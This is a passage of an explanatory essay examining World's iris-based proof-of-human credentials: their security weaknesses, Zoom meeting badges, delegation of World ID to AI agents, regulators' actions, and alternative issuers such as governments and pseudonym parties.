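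If World ran all the servers, it could rebuild the codes from their pieces. It has since handed the servers to outside institutions, including a research centre at UC Berkeley, and Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* says that neither the World Foundation nor Tools for Humanity operates any. This is an improvement, but if enough of the operators worked together, they could still rebuild the codes.

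### Selfies and meeting badges

daily.dev's *Zoom adds World ID verification to prove meeting participants are human* repeats the figure of 18 million users, which is about 0.2% of the world's population. A website that required an Orb check would exclude nearly everyone, so World also offers weaker checks. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that each company chooses whether to require a selfie, a government document or the Orb.

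In October 2026 World made its identity app available in more than 150 countries. The names of the app's checks can mislead. According to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026), "Proof of Human" requires an Orb and supports a claim that the user is unique, while "Proof of Presence" needs only a quick check on the phone. The phone check is another live test that is vulnerable to injected video, and it doesn't stop someone from passing twice.

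World's face matching for Zoom also uses a selfie, but provides stronger evidence by comparing three images: the signed face photograph from the Orb, a live selfie taken on the participant's phone, and the video that others see in the meeting. If they match, a badge appears. An impostor with a good face swap would also need the victim's phone and a way to fool its selfie check.

World and Zoom opened the feature to all of Zoom's business customers in October. Torpey (2026) reports in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* that one check keeps the badge active for 24 hours by default, and that employers can extend this to 30 days. A month-old badge is hardly evidence about the face on the screen today. World also acknowledges that the check covers only the video, so a badge doesn't show whether the voice is real or whether the speaker is reading out a model's answers.

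In an October post that Torpey reproduces, World cites a 2024 fraud against Arup, an engineering firm. An employee sent the fraudsters $25.6 million after a video call in which everyone else was a deepfake. Badges could have prevented this only if the employee had known to expect them and refused to act without them.

The business is still small. In July the World Foundation raised $52 million by selling its cryptocurrency, WLD (Dina (2026), in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). In October it launched tools for banks that combine liveness checks, credentials and verification of AI agents (Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*), but it named no bank as a customer. Torpey points out that some of the first financial firms to try the Zoom badge had bought WLD, themselves or through their crypto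 arms, so their interest is weak evidence of wider demand.

### Why faster models barely matter at enrolment

Most live tests set a task, and they stop working once models learn to do it. Enrolment at an Orb requires a body because the device scans the person's eye, so a voice model can't enrol by cutting its reply time from two seconds to 0.4.

Adler and colleagues base personhood credentials on AI's inability to pass as a person offline or to forge advanced cryptography. How long the first limit will last depends on progress in robotics and materials. The second is less certain, because cryptography relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. An AI that does mathematical research might find a way to solve them, or might more easily find an ordinary bug in the software.

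The Orb is the most valuable target. An attacker using fake eyes would have to fool its sensors once for every false identity, which is slow. But each Orb holds a secret key in a protected chip and signs the codes it produces with that key, so that the servers can reject codes from an attacker's laptop. Anyone who extracted the key could sign thousands of invented codes without scanning any eyes, until World noticed and blocked the device. The Orb has sensors that can shut it down if someone opens it, and a GPS module that shows where it is. The white paper states that no hardware of this kind is perfectly secure.

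After enrolment, the credential is only as safe as the owner's key. A thief who copies the key can act as the owner. Unlinkability makes the theft harder to notice, because no service can detect that the same person has suddenly joined 50 other services. The owner can stop the thief by changing the key, but only after discovering the theft.

Owners can also sell or lend their credentials. World argues that without a uniqueness check, AI agents would hire "human farms" to prove their humanity for them. The check limits each worker to one credential, so an operator who wants 1,000 accounts needs 1,000 people. But Idena's puppeteers recruited that many, and had to bring them back for every session. The buyer of a credential issued after one check pays the seller only once. Account recovery makes buying riskier, because the seller might take the credential back, but it does little to discourage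 renting. An expiry date would also help, although renewing a credential every month would amount to repeating a live test.

### Lending the credential to an agent

World now encourages one form of lending, in which a verified person delegates their World ID to an AI agent. Its developer tools, called AgentKit, let the agent show websites that it acts for a unique human. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* describes the first version, which works with a payment system for agents. World later opened the tools to individuals who want an agent to run errands online, according to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans behind AI*.

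This is because websites may otherwise block agents altogether. World gives the example of Amazon, which blocked an agent called Muse soon after it launched. World also argues that websites should count humans because their number is limited, while the number of agents can keep growing. If a service offered five free requests, someone running 1,000 anonymous agents could make 5,000, but if all the agents carried the same person's credential, they would share five.

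This is a sensible use of uniqueness, but it shows a website only that some person authorised the agent, and that person may have been asleep when the agent acted. South (2025) argues in *Position* for building authenticated delegation into existing web systems so that agents take only appropriate actions. Such a system would have to record what the person allowed the agent to do, because a proof of humanity alone doesn't distinguish permission to book a table from permission to empty a bank account.

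World also sells a way for developers to pause an agent until a human verifies themselves, and to keep a record of the check. The record shows that a person gave approval, but not that they read what they were approving.

### Why a credential can't show who wrote a message

A credential doesn't prove human authorship even when its owner is at the keyboard, though delegation makes this more obvious. The cryptography comes closest to linking a person with their words in the earlier protocol, where an app can ask the user to attach a message to the zero-knowledge proof. The proof then covers that exact text, and changing a single letter would invalidate it.

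However, the calculation takes the text as its input, and the proof is valid whether the owner wrote the text, copied it or asked a model for it. At most, the proof shows that someone with the key submitted the text.

### Objections and regulators

People can replace a stolen password but not an iris, so a leak of iris data would affect them for life. World says that it keeps no images and that no single server holds a readable code. Critics cited by The Next Web (2026) say that collecting iris data creates risks that cryptography doesn't fully address, especially since recruitment has disproportionately targeted lower-income communities.

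Several authorities have acted on concerns of this kind. Torpey lists the main cases:

| Place | Date | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | May 2024 | Privacy commissioner ordered scanning to stop | Collecting face and iris images was "unnecessary and excessive" |
| Kenya | May 2025 | High Court ordered deletion of biometric data | Payments in WLD had induced people to consent |
| Philippines | October 2025 | Privacy commission ordered the project to cease | Payments were "undue influence", so consent was invalid |

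Spain and Portugal also moved to stop data collection in March 2024, and Indonesia suspended the project in May 2025. German regulators have acted under European data protection law.

World's technical improvements don't resolve the objections in these rulings. Splitting up the iris codes protects them after collection, but the Kenyan and Philippine decisions concern whether people freely agreed to be scanned, and the Hong Kong decision concerns whether World needed the images. World could remove the inducement by no longer paying people. But its plan to place Orbs in clients' offices may create another kind of pressure, because employees can't easily refuse a scan their employer has arranged.

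Central control is a separate problem because whoever gives Orbs their signing keys could issue credentials to people who don't exist. Outsiders would struggle to tell these credentials from real ones because all of them are anonymous, and World has no equivalent of the headcount at a pseudonym party. World has published much of the Orb's design and the protocol's code, and auditors review the code, but this doesn't show what software a particular Orb is running. The problem matters more because the founders' ambitions include global democratic processes and a universal basic income, according to Citation Needed's *Worldcoin*.

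### Governments and meetings as issuers

A personhood credential doesn't require an eye scan. Adler and colleagues suggest that a state could issue one to everyone with a tax number without being able to trace its use. Existing digital identity cards don't offer this privacy. Estonia's card, for example, lets citizens sign contracts online but isn't designed to conceal who is signing.

World objects that government documents are ineffective for this purpose and create a risk of surveillance. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* reports the company's claim that over half of the world's population lacks an ID that a computer can verify. That is a serious gap, but even if only a quarter of the world's people had such an ID, they would outnumber those who have visited an Orb by over 100 to one. The surveillance objection is stronger against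 showing the document itself than against a zero-knowledge proof based on it. World accepts this in practice, since its own app can confirm someone's age or nationality from a government document without revealing who they are. It also released free tools for producing such proofs on phones in September 2026, as McConvey (2026) describes in *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs*.

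| Issuer | What prevents a second credential | Who could invent people | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | Comparing irises | Whoever controls the Orbs' keys | People who live far from an Orb or refuse a scan |
| A government | One tax number per person | The government | People without papers |
| A pseudonym party | Closing every door at the same moment | The organisers, unless witnesses expose them | People who can't attend |

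A government credential would be the easiest to introduce, because the offices and records already exist. It would suit a service within one country, such as a consultation on a new law. It is less suitable for a global forum, where a government could issue itself thousands of credentials to spread propaganda and a person with two nationalities could get two. A forum could limit dishonest governments by capping each country's accounts at its population, but a government could still use credentials that its citizens never claimed.
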